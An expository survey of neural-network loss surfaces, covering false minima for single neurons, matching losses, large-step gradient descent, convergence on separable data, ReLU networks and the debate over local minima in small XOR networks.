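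Twenty-one training examples are enough for a false minimum: three copies of each of the five vectors, one copy of each negative and one copy of the all $-1$ vector. With all five weights at 0.55 the error is 18.97, and at $(0.55,0.55,0.55,-10,-10)$ it is 16. Any path between the two crosses weights that add up to 1.81, where the error is above 18.98. Sontag and Sussmann did not know whether a binary data set substantially smaller than theirs would work, and Sontag called theirs the smallest he knew. They needed many more copies partly because they compared the false minimum with zero weights, which are far from the best.

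The false minimum has positive curvature in every direction, so it remains under any sufficiently small change to the error function. It still exists when the targets are slightly inside $\pm1$, and also with threshold error if the cut-off is close enough to 1. By contrast, Sontag and Sussmann noted in 1991 that threshold error has no false minima for linear units, even on non-separable data.

With a linear unit, each example's error is a convex function of the weights, so the total error is convex too. An example's gradient never shrinks as the weights move away from the minimum of its error, so the combined error of two conflicting examples has a single minimum between their separate ones. A saturating error levels off, so an example far from its target contributes almost no gradient, and the other examples can create a local minimum as if it were absent.

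### A number of minima that grows exponentially

Auer, Herbster and Warmuth (1995), in *Exponentially many local minima for single neurons*, used the same effect to create any number of local minima. They start with one input and no bias. One of their illustrations has a logistic neuron with two examples, input 10 with target 0.55 and input 0.7 with target 0.25. A weight near 0.01 nearly fits the first example and gives a total squared error of 0.06. A weight of $-1.57$ fits the second but gives an error of 0.30. The error rises to 0.32 between these weights, at about $-0.53$.

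With suitable inputs, $n$ examples produce $n$ local minima. The error on an example with a very large input has a narrow dip near zero weight. The errors on the other examples barely change over such a narrow range, so the dip remains in the total error. The older dips remain too, because the neuron is saturated on the new example there and its error is nearly constant.

For $d$ inputs, Auer and colleagues divide the examples equally among the axes, so that each example has only one nonzero input. The total error is then a sum of $d$ functions of one weight each, and any combination of their dips is a local minimum. This gives

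$$\lfloor n/d\rfloor^d$$

local minima, or $\lfloor n/2d\rfloor^d$ for a neuron with a bias. Ten examples with two inputs can produce 25 minima. The result holds for any output function and loss whose combination is continuous and bounded, which includes every bounded output function with squared error. It also requires that no weights fit the data exactly. If some weights do, Auer and colleagues prove under mild conditions that every minimum is global, much as in Hinton's argument.

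If the two-example illustration is repeated on each of ten axes, the resulting 20 examples produce 1,024 local minima, with errors from about 0.6 to 3.0, and only one is global. Gradient flow treats each axis separately and reaches the better of its two minima whenever the weight for that axis starts above $-0.53$. About 3% of runs reach the global minimum when the starting weights are Gaussian with standard deviation 1, but practically all do when the standard deviation is 0.1, so the number of minima alone is a poor guide to how training will go.

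Auer and colleagues left open whether natural data can produce exponentially many minima. Mei, Bai and Montanari (2016), in *The Landscape of Empirical Risk for Non-convex Losses*, studied data that follow the neuron's own model, with random inputs and labels of 0 or 1, where a sigmoid neuron with some true weights gives the probability of a 1. They proved that, under technical conditions, once the number of examples exceeds roughly $d\log d$, the squared error has a single local minimum within a bounded region of weights, and gradient descent converges to it exponentially fast. With that many examples, the slope and curvature of the error are close to those on unlimited data everywhere in the region, so the sample creates no extra minima.

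A large sample does not rule out false minima without the assumption about the labels. Repeating each of the 125 examples a thousand times multiplies the error by a thousand and leaves the false minimum where it was. Those labels cannot come from a sigmoid neuron, because weights that give the right proportions for the five pairs would almost always give the last vector the wrong label.

Without assumptions on the data, no efficient method can be expected to get close to the lowest squared error. *Training a Single Sigmoidal Neuron Is Hard* (Síma, 2002) proves that it is NP-hard to find weights whose total squared error is within $(\beta-\alpha)^2$ of the lowest, where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are the limits of the neuron's output. For a logistic neuron this margin is 1, the squared error on one completely wrong example. This worst-case result applies to every algorithm, not just gradient descent.

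### A loss matched to the output function

The remedy that Auer and colleagues describe is to change the loss. For an increasing, differentiable output function $\phi$, they define the matching loss of output $\hat y$ for target $y$ as

$$L_\phi(y,\hat y)=\int_{\phi^{-1}(y)}^{\phi^{-1}(\hat y)}(\phi(z)-y)\,dz .$$

*Worst-Case Loss Bounds for Single Neurons* also uses such a loss to prevent spurious minima. The matching loss is squared error (up to a factor of ½) if $\phi$ is the identity, and cross-entropy if $\phi$ is the logistic function.

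For an input $x$ with target $y$, the gradient of the matching loss with respect to the weights is $(\phi(w\cdot x)-y)\,x$. The gradient of squared error has an extra factor of $\phi'(w\cdot x)$, which approaches zero when the neuron saturates. The curvature of the matching loss in a direction $v$ is $\phi'(w\cdot x)(v\cdot x)^2$, which is never negative, so the loss on each example is convex. The total loss is also convex, whether or not the data are separable.

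For tanh with target 1, the matching loss is $\ln(1+e^{-2s})$. On the 125 examples, each opposed pair still has its own minimum at $u=15$. But at the old false minimum, the 45 copies contribute a gradient of magnitude 90 on every weight, compared with less than 0.001 under squared error. The only minimum is near $(0.73,0.85,0.85,-2.17,-2.17)$, and it misclassifies five examples. Its squared error is 21.6, not far above the 19 that other weights achieve.

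Gollakota, Gopalan and colleagues (2023) explained this closeness in *Agnostically Learning Single-Index Models using Omnipredictors*. They proved that if the slope of the output function always lies between two positive numbers $a$ and $b$, minimising the matching loss gives a squared error at most $b/a$ times the lowest possible with weights of the same bounded size. The slope of the logistic function has no positive lower bound, but they proved a similar guarantee for it, up to logarithmic factors, when very large inputs are rare enough. This is compatible with Síma's result, because getting within a constant factor of the lowest error is a weaker requirement than getting within a fixed amount of it.

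The minimum of a convex loss need not misclassify as few examples as possible, either. This contradicts Wittner and Denker's suggestion that gradient descent on a well-formed error function satisfies as many examples as it can when it cannot satisfy all of them. For example, a neuron with one weight and no bias might need to produce a positive sum for three examples with input 1 and one with input $-10$. Any positive weight misclassifies only one example, but cross-entropy is lowest at a weight of about $-0.16$, which misclassifies three. At zero weight, the large input contributes ten times as much to the gradient as each of the others, and in the opposite direction.

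### Large steps on a convex surface

On a convex surface with a finite minimum, gradient flow always reaches the minimum, but gradient descent with large steps may not. For separable data, large steps are safe and fast because the minimum lies at infinity. *Improved Convergence of Large Stepsize Gradient Descent for Logistic Regression* proves that a step size of $1/\epsilon$ reduces the loss to $\epsilon$ in a number of steps that grows only as a power of $\ln(1/\epsilon)$. For non-separable data, the minimum is finite under mild conditions, and *Finite-Sample Performance of Gradient Descent in Logistic Regression with Gaussian Design* (2026) notes that descent necessarily becomes unstable above some step size.

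If $\lambda$ is the largest curvature at the minimum, the threshold is $2/\lambda$. This can be far above the classical limit of $2/L$, where $L$ is the largest curvature anywhere on the surface. For a logistic neuron trained on fifteen copies of the input 1 and one of the input $-1$, all with the same label, and a loss averaged over the examples, $2/L$ is 8 and $2/\lambda$ is about 34.

Meng, Orvieto and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Descent on Logistic Regression with Non-Separable Data and Large Step Sizes*, asked whether gradient descent reaches the minimum for every step size below $2/\lambda$. It does if it starts close enough to the minimum. With one weight, they proved that it converges from any starting point for step sizes up to $1/\lambda$. But for any $c$ between 1 and 2, there is a dataset on which gradient descent with step size $c/\lambda$ settles into a stable cycle from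 some starting points. With two or more weights, such datasets exist for every positive $c$, however small.

One of their examples has 250 copies of input 1, 200 copies of $-1$ and 15 copies of 70, all with the same label. The minimum is at a weight of about 0.22, and the step size is $1.5/\lambda$. While the weight is clearly positive, the inputs of 70 are on the correct side and contribute almost nothing to the gradient. A step that takes the weight to about $-0.1$ puts them on the wrong side, and the next step moves the weight to about 14.5. The weight then falls by up to 2.7 per step, overshoots the minimum and lands at $-0.1$ again. This cycle repeats every seven steps. With the same step size, gradient descent converges if it starts close enough to 0.22.

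These cycles depend on a few huge inputs. On two real datasets with inputs scaled to between $-1$ and 1, Meng and colleagues tried 1,024 random starts for each step size and saw no clear cycles at step sizes below $2/\lambda$. Above that threshold, gradient descent entered cycles whose length doubled repeatedly as the step size grew, and it eventually became chaotic.

In *Gradient Descent on Logistic Regression*, Meng, Goujaud and colleagues (2025) tested whether giving every input the same length would rule out cycles. It does in one dimension for every step size below $2/\lambda$, even if the largest input is up to four times the smallest, but it does not in the plane. They used AI tools to find a counterexample with 800 copies of $(1,0)$, one of $(-1,0)$ and four each of $(0.28,0.96)$ and $(0.28,-0.96)$, again all with the same label. At a step size of about $1.88/\lambda$, the weights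 can alternate forever between two points, one above the horizontal axis and one below. At the upper point, the copies of $(0.28,-0.96)$ have smaller sums than those of $(0.28,0.96)$ and move the weights down too far. At the lower point, the copies of $(0.28,0.96)$ move them back up.

The inputs there have equal lengths but very unequal counts. Meng and colleagues also proved that if the inputs are spread uniformly over the sphere, gradient descent on the average loss over unlimited data converges from any starting point at any step size below $2/\lambda$. They expect the same for large finite samples but have not proved it. Nobody knows $\lambda$ before finding the minimum, but $2/L$ can be computed from the inputs alone and is always safe.

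## Hidden layers on separable classes: conditions under which descent succeeds

A single neuron trained on threshold error, which does not penalize overshooting a target, separates any two linearly separable classes. A hidden layer puts this guarantee in doubt because the error signals pass back through a second set of weights, which can shrink them or change their sign. Gori and Tesi (1992), in *On the problem of local minima in backpropagation*, proved that backpropagation still converges when the classes are linearly separable. Brady and colleagues had shown three years earlier that networks with hidden layers can fail on such classes. The two results can both be right because they concern different error functions.

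### The conditions

The theorem for separable classes covers networks with one hidden layer. Scarselli, in *Fundamentals of artificial neural networks*, gives the architecture as sigmoid outputs, one per class, with separate hidden units for each output. Nguyen and Hein (2017), in *The Loss Surface of Deep and Wide Neural Networks*, recover the result under these conditions:

- A hyperplane divides each class from all the others.
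- The output function of every unit is smooth and strictly increasing.
- The matrix of weights into the output layer has full column rank. If each output has its own hidden units, this means only that each output has at least one nonzero incoming weight.
- The cost of an output is zero at or beyond its target and rises as the output falls short of it.

Threshold error meets the last condition. So does the squared hinge loss, $\max(0,1-y\hat y)^2$ for an output $\hat y$ and a class label $y=\pm1$.

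### Why the gradient cannot vanish

Take a network with one output, and let every input $x_i$ include a constant 1 for the bias. Hidden unit $k$ has incoming weights $w_k$ and outgoing weight $a_k$, and $\delta_i$ is the derivative of the error with respect to the output unit's weighted sum on example $i$. Backpropagation gives

$$\frac{\partial E}{\partial w_k}=a_k\sum_i \delta_i\,f'(w_k\cdot x_i)\,x_i .$$

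At a critical point this is zero. Now take the dot product with a separating vector $u$, for which $u\cdot x_i$ is positive in one class and negative in the other:

$$a_k\sum_i \delta_i\,f'(w_k\cdot x_i)\,(u\cdot x_i)=0 .$$

If an example in the positive class is short of its target, raising the output lowers the error, so $\delta_i$ is negative. In the negative class, $\delta_i$ and $u\cdot x_i$ both have the opposite sign. Every product $\delta_i(u\cdot x_i)$ is therefore negative or zero, and the slopes $f'$ are positive, so the terms of the sum cannot cancel. Unless $a_k=0$, every $\delta_i$ is zero, so every output is at or beyond its target and the error is zero.

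The rank condition excludes the case where all the outgoing weights are zero and the network outputs a constant. Such points can be critical, but they are then strict saddles. At these points, moving $w_k$ along $u$ leaves the error unchanged but gives it a nonzero slope in $a_k$. The Hessian therefore has a zero on the diagonal and a nonzero mixed term, which implies negative curvature. So with one output and this cost, the surface has no spurious local minimum at finite weights.

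The argument is harder to extend to hidden units that several outputs share. Each example then sends back a negative signal through the output for its own class and positive signals through the others. The combined signal at a shared hidden unit can be negative for some members of a class and positive for others, so the terms can cancel. A second hidden layer creates the same problem even with one output. Nguyen and Hein state their theorem for any number of layers and outputs, but the induction has a gap. The proof establishes that one hidden unit's signals do not cancel when multiplied by the slopes of some other unit, then treats the two units as the same. With two outputs and shared tanh units, the gradient for the first layer can vanish at nonzero error even though the output weights have full rank. The theorem might still hold in such cases, because the gradient for the output layer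 must also vanish at a critical point, but the proof does not establish this.

Gori and Tesi also had a more general theorem for squared error and any number of layers, which Nguyen and Hein restate. Under this theorem, a critical point is a global minimum if every weight matrix above the first has full column rank and the signals at the first hidden layer, weighted by the inputs, sum to zero only when all the signals are zero. Full column rank requires each of these layers to be no wider than the one below. If one hidden unit fed two outputs, for example, it would receive only a single combination of their signals, which could be zero when neither signal was. The condition on the signals depends on the weights at every critical point, and Gori and Tesi wrote that it is "quite hard to understand its practical meaning". This condition holds if the training inputs, with the constant 1 added,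 are linearly independent, but that limits the number of examples to at most one more than the number of input variables.

*On the Origin of Deep Learning* (2017) lists a pyramidal shape, a minimum number of inputs and separable data among the requirements. This conflates the conditions of the two theorems. Linearly independent inputs are always separable, but classes can be separable with any number of examples.

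### No bad minimum, but still no separation

Descent can fail even when there are no false critical points, because the weights can grow without limit while the hidden units saturate. This can happen in a network with two inputs, one tanh hidden unit, a tanh output and no biases. As in the earlier examples, we multiply each input by its class sign, so every vector needs a positive output. The resulting vectors are $(1,0)$, $(0,1)$ and $(1,-10)$, and incoming weights of $(1,0.05)$ separate them.

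Suppose training starts with incoming weights of $(1,1)$ and an outgoing weight of 1, and uses threshold error with a cut-off of 0.9. The hidden unit's weighted sums are 1, 1 and $-9$, so it is almost completely saturated on the third vector. The first two vectors increase both incoming weights, which lowers the third vector's sum further, while the outgoing weight settles at a compromise near 0.31. The outputs approach 0.3, 0.3 and $-0.3$, and the error approaches 2.16 and never falls below it. A single neuron with the same error function and starting weights would eventually separate these vectors, by the theorem of Sontag and Sussmann. The hidden unit removes that guarantee because the outgoing weight can settle at a value that suits the majority of the vectors. Adding biases would not help if the training set also held each vector's mirror image in the other class, since biases that start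 at zero would then stay at zero.

Updating the weights after each example, rather than after a full sweep, raises a further difficulty because each update follows the gradient of only one example. Gori and Maggini (1996), in *Optimal convergence of on-line backpropagation*, proved that this procedure converges to an optimal solution on linearly separable patterns, and they present the result as a companion to Rosenblatt's perceptron theorem. Separability matters here because, with threshold error, the gradient on every example is zero at zero error, so the updates stop. If the classes conflicted, the gradients at a minimum would sum to zero without each being zero, and updates with a fixed step size would keep moving the weights. But any such theorem needs a condition that excludes saturated runs like the one above, because small updates after each example lead to the same outcome.

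### Why Brady's networks failed

The proof fails when the cost function penalises overshooting, because the terms in the sum can then cancel, as they did for a single neuron.

The earlier training set of 2,001 vectors shows this with a hidden layer too. It has a thousand copies each of $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$ and one copy of $(-2,1)$, all with target 0.9. With one linear hidden unit in front of the tanh output, the network can compute only what a single neuron computes, so its lowest squared error is still 3.22, and the weights that reach it still misclassify $(-2,1)$. The classes are separable, the outgoing weight is nonzero and the hidden unit's slope is positive, so only the cost violates the conditions. With threshold error, every critical point with a nonzero outgoing weight separates the classes.

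A tanh hidden unit happens to remove this particular minimum even under ordinary squared error. Setting the derivatives for the incoming weights $w_1,w_2$ and the outgoing weight to zero, and eliminating the error signals, gives

$$\sinh(2w_1)\,\big[1-\cosh(2w_2-2w_1)\big]=0,$$

provided the outgoing weight is not zero. Either $w_1=0$ or $w_1=w_2$, and neither is compatible with the original equations. The only critical points left are saddles where the outgoing weight is zero. The error can now get as close to zero as desired, with an outgoing weight near 1.47 and large incoming weights in the direction $(1,3)$, because the saturated hidden unit gives all three vectors nearly the same output.

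Hidden units can therefore prevent this kind of failure, but Brady and colleagues showed that they do not always do so. Setting the targets at the sigmoid's limits would also restore the sign argument, but it would not address saturation.

### Leaky ReLU: the perceptron proof again

ReLU units do not saturate for large positive sums, but their slope is exactly zero for negative sums, so the sign argument fails there. For a negative sum $s$, a leaky ReLU returns $\alpha s$ instead of zero, where $\alpha$ is between 0 and 1, so its slope is positive everywhere.

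*SGD Learns Over-parameterized Networks that Provably Generalize on Linearly Separable Data* (2017) gives guarantees for stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which updates the weights on one or a few randomly chosen examples at a time, in networks with leaky ReLU units. A version of the perceptron proof shows why the size of the network need not matter. Take $K$ hidden units with outgoing weights fixed at $\pm1/\sqrt K$, start the incoming weights at zero, and train on the hinge loss $\max(0,1-y\hat y)$ with step size $\eta$. Suppose no input is longer than $r$ and a unit vector separates the classes with margin $\rho$. Stack all the incoming weights into one long vector $W$, and let $W^*$ contain a copy of the separating vector for each unit, with the sign of that unit's outgoing weight. Each update raises $W\cdot W^*$ by at least $\eta\alpha\rho\sqrt K$. It raises $\|W\|^2$ by at most $2\eta+\eta^2r^2$,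 because it happens only when $y\hat y<1$. Since $\|W^*\|=\sqrt K$, the number of updates $M$ satisfies

$$M\;\le\;\frac{r^2+2/\eta}{\alpha^2\rho^2}.$$

The width $K$ cancels, so the limit on updates is the same for ten hidden units as for ten thousand. For the logical function AND, with $r^2=3$, $\rho^2=1/3$, $\alpha=0.1$ and $\eta=1$, training takes at most 1,500 updates to reach zero loss on every example. However many weights the network has, their final values depend only on the examples that caused updates. Because these examples are so few, the network has limited scope to overfit. The paper also attributes good generalisation to this compression.

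As $\alpha$ approaches zero, the bound grows without limit, so it does not cover plain ReLU. The paper reports the same restriction and attributes it to spurious local minima. It still predicts similar results for overparameterised ReLU networks, because they work well in practice.

### What plain ReLU adds to the surface

*The Multilinear Structure of ReLU Networks* (Laurent and von Brecht, 2017) describes those minima for the hinge loss, which is piecewise linear like the units. As long as no unit switches on or off and no example crosses the edge of the hinge, the loss is linear in each layer's weights when the other layers stay fixed. The loss then has zero curvature along each individual weight, so any upward curvature in one direction comes with downward curvature in another. A local minimum must therefore lie in a flat region, on its boundary, or at a kink.

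For a network with one hidden layer of leaky ReLU units and separable classes, every critical point is provably either a global minimum or a point where all the hidden layer's outgoing weights are zero. At a kink, "critical" means that some weighted average of the nearby gradients is zero. If the two classes also carry equal total weight in the loss, every local minimum is global.

Without equal class weights, a false minimum can exist even when the classes are separable. Let $(-1,1)$ and $(1,1)$ be positive examples and $(0,0)$ a negative one, each counted once. Suppose the network has one leaky unit that reads only the first coordinate, with an outgoing weight of zero and an output bias of 1. The network outputs 1 for every input, so the positive examples have zero loss and the negative one has a loss of 2. After any small change to the weights, the output for the negative example still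 lies between the outputs for the other two. Lowering it therefore lowers at least one positive output by as much or more, so the total loss cannot fall below 2. This is a false minimum, since the second coordinate separates the classes. Counting the negative example twice gives the classes equal weight and removes the false minimum.

With plain ReLU, bad minima remain even when the classes have equal weight. Laurent and von Brecht prove that at any critical point, an example with nonzero loss must have every hidden unit either switched off or disconnected from the output. In the simplest case, the network has one input and no output bias, and the two examples are $x=1$, which is positive, and $x=-1$, which is negative. If every hidden unit has a positive incoming weight and no bias, all of them are off at $x=-1$, and no small change to the weights switches one on. The output there is 0,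 so the loss on that example is stuck at 1. A single leaky unit with $\alpha=0.1$ and an incoming weight of 1 does not get stuck, because raising its outgoing weight to 10 gives outputs of 10 and $-1$ and a loss of zero.

How often descent ends in such a minimum depends partly on the starting weights. If they are symmetric about zero and there are no biases, a given input switches off all $K$ units with probability $2^{-K}$, which is one in two for a single unit and about one in a thousand for ten. Training can also switch units off later. *Learning ReLU Networks on Linearly Separable Data* (Wang, 2018) adds random noise to SGD and proves that the modified algorithm trains any one-hidden-layer ReLU network to a global optimum of the hinge loss on separable data, despite infinitely many bad local minima.

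With three or more classes, the description in terms of dead units no longer holds. Laurent and von Brecht give a four-class example with a false minimum where units are active on examples that still have positive loss. To remedy this, they give each class its own copy of the hidden layer and penalise differences between the copies, an architecture similar to the one in Scarselli's account of the older theorem. For any positive penalty, the copies are identical at every critical point of the penalised loss, and each class satisfies the conditions of its own two-class problem, so signals from different classes cannot cancel in a shared unit.

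### What the theorem is worth

A perceptron is already guaranteed to solve every problem the theorem covers, from any starting weights. *On the Origin of Deep Learning* questions the result's relevance for this reason. Gori later took a similar view in *Learning Efficiently with Neural Networks*, where he, Frasconi and Sperduti describe the restriction to separable patterns as a way to avoid local minima by putting "generality aside" in favour of "easy" problems.

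They also found that the idea behind the proof applies beyond separable inputs. They study recursive networks, which process labelled graphs node by node, on drawings of police officers made of connected blocks. If a type of block, such as a skirt, occurs only in positive examples, one weight receives gradient contributions from positive examples alone. Those contributions cannot cancel, so the error surface has no suboptimal stationary point, provided the network can fit the data. The same drawings may not be separable when written as fixed-length lists, because the skirt's position in the list varies.

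The argument also extends to classes that are separable at a hidden layer instead of at the input. If the outputs of the last hidden layer are separable at a critical point, each output unit is a single neuron on separable data, and with a one-sided cost the error must be zero. Nguyen and Hein expect training to bring large networks to this condition but leave open whether any architecture guarantees it. *Rank Lifting and Random Non-Linear Maps* shows that, before training, a random hidden layer makes the representations of a set of inputs linearly independent once its width exceeds a threshold that depends on the input dimension and the smallest angle between inputs. A linear classifier can then fit any labels, though training may change the representations.

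Gori and Tesi claimed that the advantage of hidden layers on separable data was better generalisation. They report that multilayer networks outperformed perceptrons on new examples in several experiments. This is weak evidence that the hidden layer itself helped, because the perceptron rule stops at the first separating hyperplane it finds, so part of the gain could come from the training method. A maximum-margin linear classifier would have been a stricter comparison.

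*Provable Generalization of SGD-trained Neural Networks of Any Width* (2021) proves that, for a broad class of data distributions, leaky ReLU networks with one hidden layer generalise almost as well as the best linear classifier, but it does not show that they do better. The result holds for any width and initialisation, even if an adversary has corrupted some labels so that the training set is no longer separable.

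## XOR: a dispute over local minima in the smallest non-separable problem

No single unit can compute XOR, because no line divides (0,1) and (1,0) from (0,0) and (1,1). Two hidden units are enough. That network has only nine weights, counting biases, but people have disagreed for decades about whether its error surface has bad local minima. Most of the disagreement concerns hidden units that are almost saturated.

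### Weights that solve it

In *Learning XOR*, Bland (1998) gives a solution in which each unit computes a simple logical function. Each unit outputs 1 if its weighted sum is at least zero and 0 otherwise.

| Unit | Weights | Bias | Function |
|---|---|---|---|
| first hidden unit | −1, −1 | 1.5 | not both inputs |
| second hidden unit | 1, 1 | −0.5 | at least one input |
| output unit | 1, 1 | −1.5 | both hidden units on |

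With logistic units, the same weights are too small. The four outputs lie between 0.42 and 0.44, and the squared error summed over the four patterns is 0.995. Multiplying every weight by 10 brings the outputs within 0.01 of their targets and reduces the error to about 0.0002.

A smaller network has one hidden unit and direct links from the inputs to the output, with seven weights in all. It can solve XOR exactly if the targets are 0.1 and 0.9. In one solution, the hidden unit has incoming weights of 4 and 4 and a bias of −6. The output has a weight of 5.99 on each direct link, a weight of −13.63 from the hidden unit, and a bias of −2.16. The hidden unit detects the pattern (1,1) and cancels the combined input from the two direct links.

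### Stuck runs and the plateau around zero

Early experiments with two hidden units usually succeeded. Rumelhart and colleagues had about two runs get stuck out of several hundred. Fahlman's *XOR*, a collection of benchmark results, reports that Jacobs later discarded one of 25 runs with standard backpropagation and two of 25 with a faster variant. Fahlman restarted 14 of his own 100 runs, but only because they exceeded a limit of 40 passes through the data. A modern rerun, cybertronai's *XOR*, solved the problem in 25 of 30 runs with two hidden units and in 29 of 30 with one hidden unit and direct links. A run that fails within a fixed number of steps may be at a local minimum or just on a plateau, so these counts cannot settle the dispute.

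Hirose and colleagues, whose 1991 results Bland reproduces, found that failures depended strongly on the starting weights. All runs failed when the weights started within ±0.05, none failed within ±0.5 or ±1, and half failed within ±5. They concluded that there was a local minimum around zero.

The point with all weights zero is in fact a saddle, but an extremely flat one. Every output there is 0.5, and the errors on the four patterns cancel in such a way that only an interaction between the two inputs can reduce the total. A hidden unit with bias $w_0$, incoming weights $w_1,w_2$ and a small outgoing weight $v$ changes the error through this interaction by about

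$$-\tfrac1{64}\,v\,w_1w_2\,(w_1+w_2+2w_0).$$

This is a product of four small numbers, so halving all the weights makes it 16 times smaller. The surface has no downward curvature at zero, and gradient descent moves away from zero about as slowly as it does in the four-factor chain of linear units.

Two recent experiments show this delay. In cybertronai's runs, narrowing the starting range from ±0.5 to ±0.3 raised the median training time from 730 to 1,648 passes. In *Dissecting a Small Artificial Neural Network*, Yang, Arora and Bachmann (2025) started all weights between 0 and 0.1 and used a learning rate of 0.1. The error stayed near its value at zero weights for about 70,000 steps, then dropped suddenly. Bland could not reproduce the full effect that Hirose and colleagues reported, but he found descending paths from zero weights to solutions.

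After the drop, Yang and colleagues found that the error fell roughly in proportion to $1/t$ after $t$ steps, while the weights kept growing. Both results follow from using targets of 0 and 1. When an output is a small distance $q$ from its target, gradient descent on the squared error moves the weighted sum away from zero at a rate proportional to $q^2$. Since $q$ shrinks exponentially as the sum moves away from zero, $q$ falls at a rate proportional to $q^3$, so the squared error $q^2$ falls like $1/t$.

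### One hidden unit with direct links

Sprinkhuizen-Kuyper and Boers gave the first proof that settled part of the dispute. They showed that in the seven-weight network, every critical point with nonzero error is a saddle and there are no local minima at infinity. They sketched the proof in 1994 and published it in full in 1996.

Their proof distinguishes two kinds of critical point. At those with zero error, the gradient for each pattern is zero. At any other finite critical point, some patterns have nonzero gradients, but the gradients sum to zero. Points of this second kind form sets of at most two dimensions in the seven-dimensional weight space, and from each of them the error decreases in some direction. With targets of 0.1 and 0.9, the saddles have errors of 0.64, 0.807 and 0.815. (The published figures are half as large because they include a factor of ½.) Gradient descent from small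 weights starts with an error near 0.64, so it can encounter only the lowest of the three.

The saddles are easy to mistake for minima. Sprinkhuizen-Kuyper and Boers plotted the error near one saddle against each of the seven weights in turn, and the saddle looked like a local minimum because the error falls only when several weights change together.

They also tried starting with every weight at exactly zero. Batch learning made no progress because the total gradient is zero there. Learning that updated the weights after each pattern escaped this point and reached almost zero error, even with a learning rate of 0.01 and no momentum.

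They concluded that training reaches zero error with probability one, because the saddles fill no volume. This shows that a random starting point is almost surely not a saddle, but it doesn't rule out descent converging to one. On the curve $E=w^3$, for example, the only critical point is $w=0$, yet gradient flow from every positive $w$ converges to it. The theorems on strict saddles do not rule this out for XOR, since the saddle at zero weights is flat. The proof therefore supports its description of the surface better than its conclusion about training.

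### Two hidden units: the points that looked like minima

The nine-weight network is harder to analyse. Blum (1989), in *Approximation of Boolean Functions by Sigmoidal Networks*, claimed to prove that the network has a continuous set of local minima with nonzero error. Sprinkhuizen-Kuyper and Boers later proved that these points are saddles.

In 1991, Lisboa and Perantonis published what they called a complete solution. They used targets of 0.1 and 0.9 and listed four types of supposed local minimum. Apart from versions that exchange the roles of the patterns, the outputs are:

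| Type | (0,0) | (0,1) | (1,0) | (1,1) | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.64 |
| b | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.32 |
| c | 0.1 | 0.633 | 0.633 | 0.633 | 0.427 |
| d | 0.367 | 0.367 | 0.9 | 0.367 | 0.427 |

In each case the network gives the same output for some patterns, the average of their targets. Sprinkhuizen-Kuyper and Boers proved that type a is a saddle. The other types involve saturated hidden units.

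Bland reproduces the weights of a type c example. The first hidden unit has two incoming weights of −13.709, a bias of 1.394 and an outgoing weight of −3.421. It is on for (0,0) and almost completely off for the other three patterns. The second has two incoming weights of 6.015, a bias of 5.217 and an outgoing weight of 0.438. It is on for all four patterns, so it acts almost like a constant. The output bias is 0.109.

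The second unit is not quite constant, however. Its output is 0.999987 for (0,1) and (1,0), and 0.99999997 for (1,1). A large enough outgoing weight can amplify this difference enough to solve XOR. With the hidden units' incoming weights and biases fixed, zero error requires an outgoing weight of about −330,000 from the second unit and about −2,200 from the first, with a higher output bias to compensate. Moving in a straight line from the original output weights to these raises the outputs for (0,1) and (1,0), lowers the output for (1,1), and leaves the output for (0,0) essentially unchanged. The total error decreases along the whole line, so the original point is not a local minimum.

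Gradient descent has almost no chance of following this path. The error falls by only about 0.000003 when the second unit's outgoing weight changes by 1, and that weight has to change by hundreds of thousands. The gradient also pushes the second unit slightly further into saturation, because its outgoing weight is positive and the outputs for (0,1) and (1,0) are too low. This makes the difference between the patterns, and therefore the slope of the path, even smaller.

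### The verdict depends on infinity

If the hidden units saturate completely, which requires infinite weights, the second unit becomes exactly constant and the path disappears, while the error is still 0.427. As long as the outgoing weight stays positive, making the large weights finite again in nearly the same proportions can only raise the error, so this is a local minimum at infinity.

It is also part of a flat shelf. When the second unit is exactly constant, lowering its outgoing weight and raising the output bias by the same amount leaves the error unchanged. The shelf ends where the outgoing weight reaches zero. Below zero, making the second unit slightly less saturated lowers the error.

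The two results on this network appear contradictory because they use different definitions of a local minimum. Hamey found none, while Sprinkhuizen-Kuyper and Boers, who require only that a minimum have no lower neighbour, count regions where one or both hidden units saturate for at least two patterns. They proved that the boundary points of these regions are saddles, and that a strictly decreasing path leads from every finite point to zero error. They had treated the finite case in a companion paper, *The error surface of the 2-2-1 XOR network* (1998). *The Loss Surface of XOR Artificial Neural Networks* (Mehta, Zhao and colleagues, 2018) likewise summarises this work as finding minima only when some weights are effectively infinite.

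For finite weights, then, the answer is no. But a run can stall for an impractically long time, and rounding can stop it altogether. A logistic unit outputs exactly 1 when its weighted sum is above about 17 in single precision, or about 37 in double precision. Its computed slope is then exactly zero, so its incoming weights stop changing. Sprinkhuizen-Kuyper and Boers used this kind of effect to explain why experiments with higher numerical precision find fewer "local minima".

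Bland checked all five published example points numerically. He first ran backpropagation, which failed on the four saturated ones. On one example of type b, the error stayed above 0.5 for 100,000 iterations. He then searched separately for a path along which the error never rises, changing the weights by small fixed amounts, and found one from every point to at least one solution. He used targets of 0 and 1, so his surface differs slightly from Lisboa and Perantonis's. The straight path for type c uses their targets, so it is stronger evidence against that particular claim.

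### Three hidden units and a result thought proven

A third hidden unit appears to rule out bad minima. The output unit then has three incoming weights and a bias, so there are four adjustable numbers for four patterns. Each pattern produces a vector made up of the three hidden units' outputs and the constant bias input. If these four vectors are linearly independent, some choice of output weights and bias fits every target exactly. Moving straight towards that choice reduces the error on every pattern that is not yet correct.

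Almost every setting of the hidden weights meets this condition. The exceptions have zero volume, but they still matter. A small change to the hidden weights can restore independence, but the output weights needed to fit the targets may then be enormous, so the solution may be far away. The small change may also raise the error.

In *A local minimum for the 2-3-1 XOR network*, Sprinkhuizen-Kuyper and Boers (1999) found a region of local minima with nonzero error in a network with three hidden units trained on the four XOR patterns. This contradicted a theorem, previously thought proven, that networks with one fewer hidden unit than training patterns have no such minima. They showed that the original proof works only with an unusual definition of a local minimum.

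Adding a third hidden unit does not remove the saturated shelf from the previous example. If the new unit is on for all four patterns, like the second, and has a positive outgoing weight, the error at infinity is still 0.427, and nearby finite weights give no lower error.

Shen (2016), in *Towards a Mathematical Understanding of the Difficulty in Learning*, explains the failure through the rank of the matrix of derivatives of the outputs with respect to the weights. If this matrix has rank four, the error on every pattern is zero wherever the gradient is zero. Shen shows that the guaranteed rank is only two with two hidden units and three with three hidden units, and concludes that both networks can have bad minima. Low rank allows a critical point with nonzero error, but that point may be a saddle, as it always is with two hidden units and finite weights.

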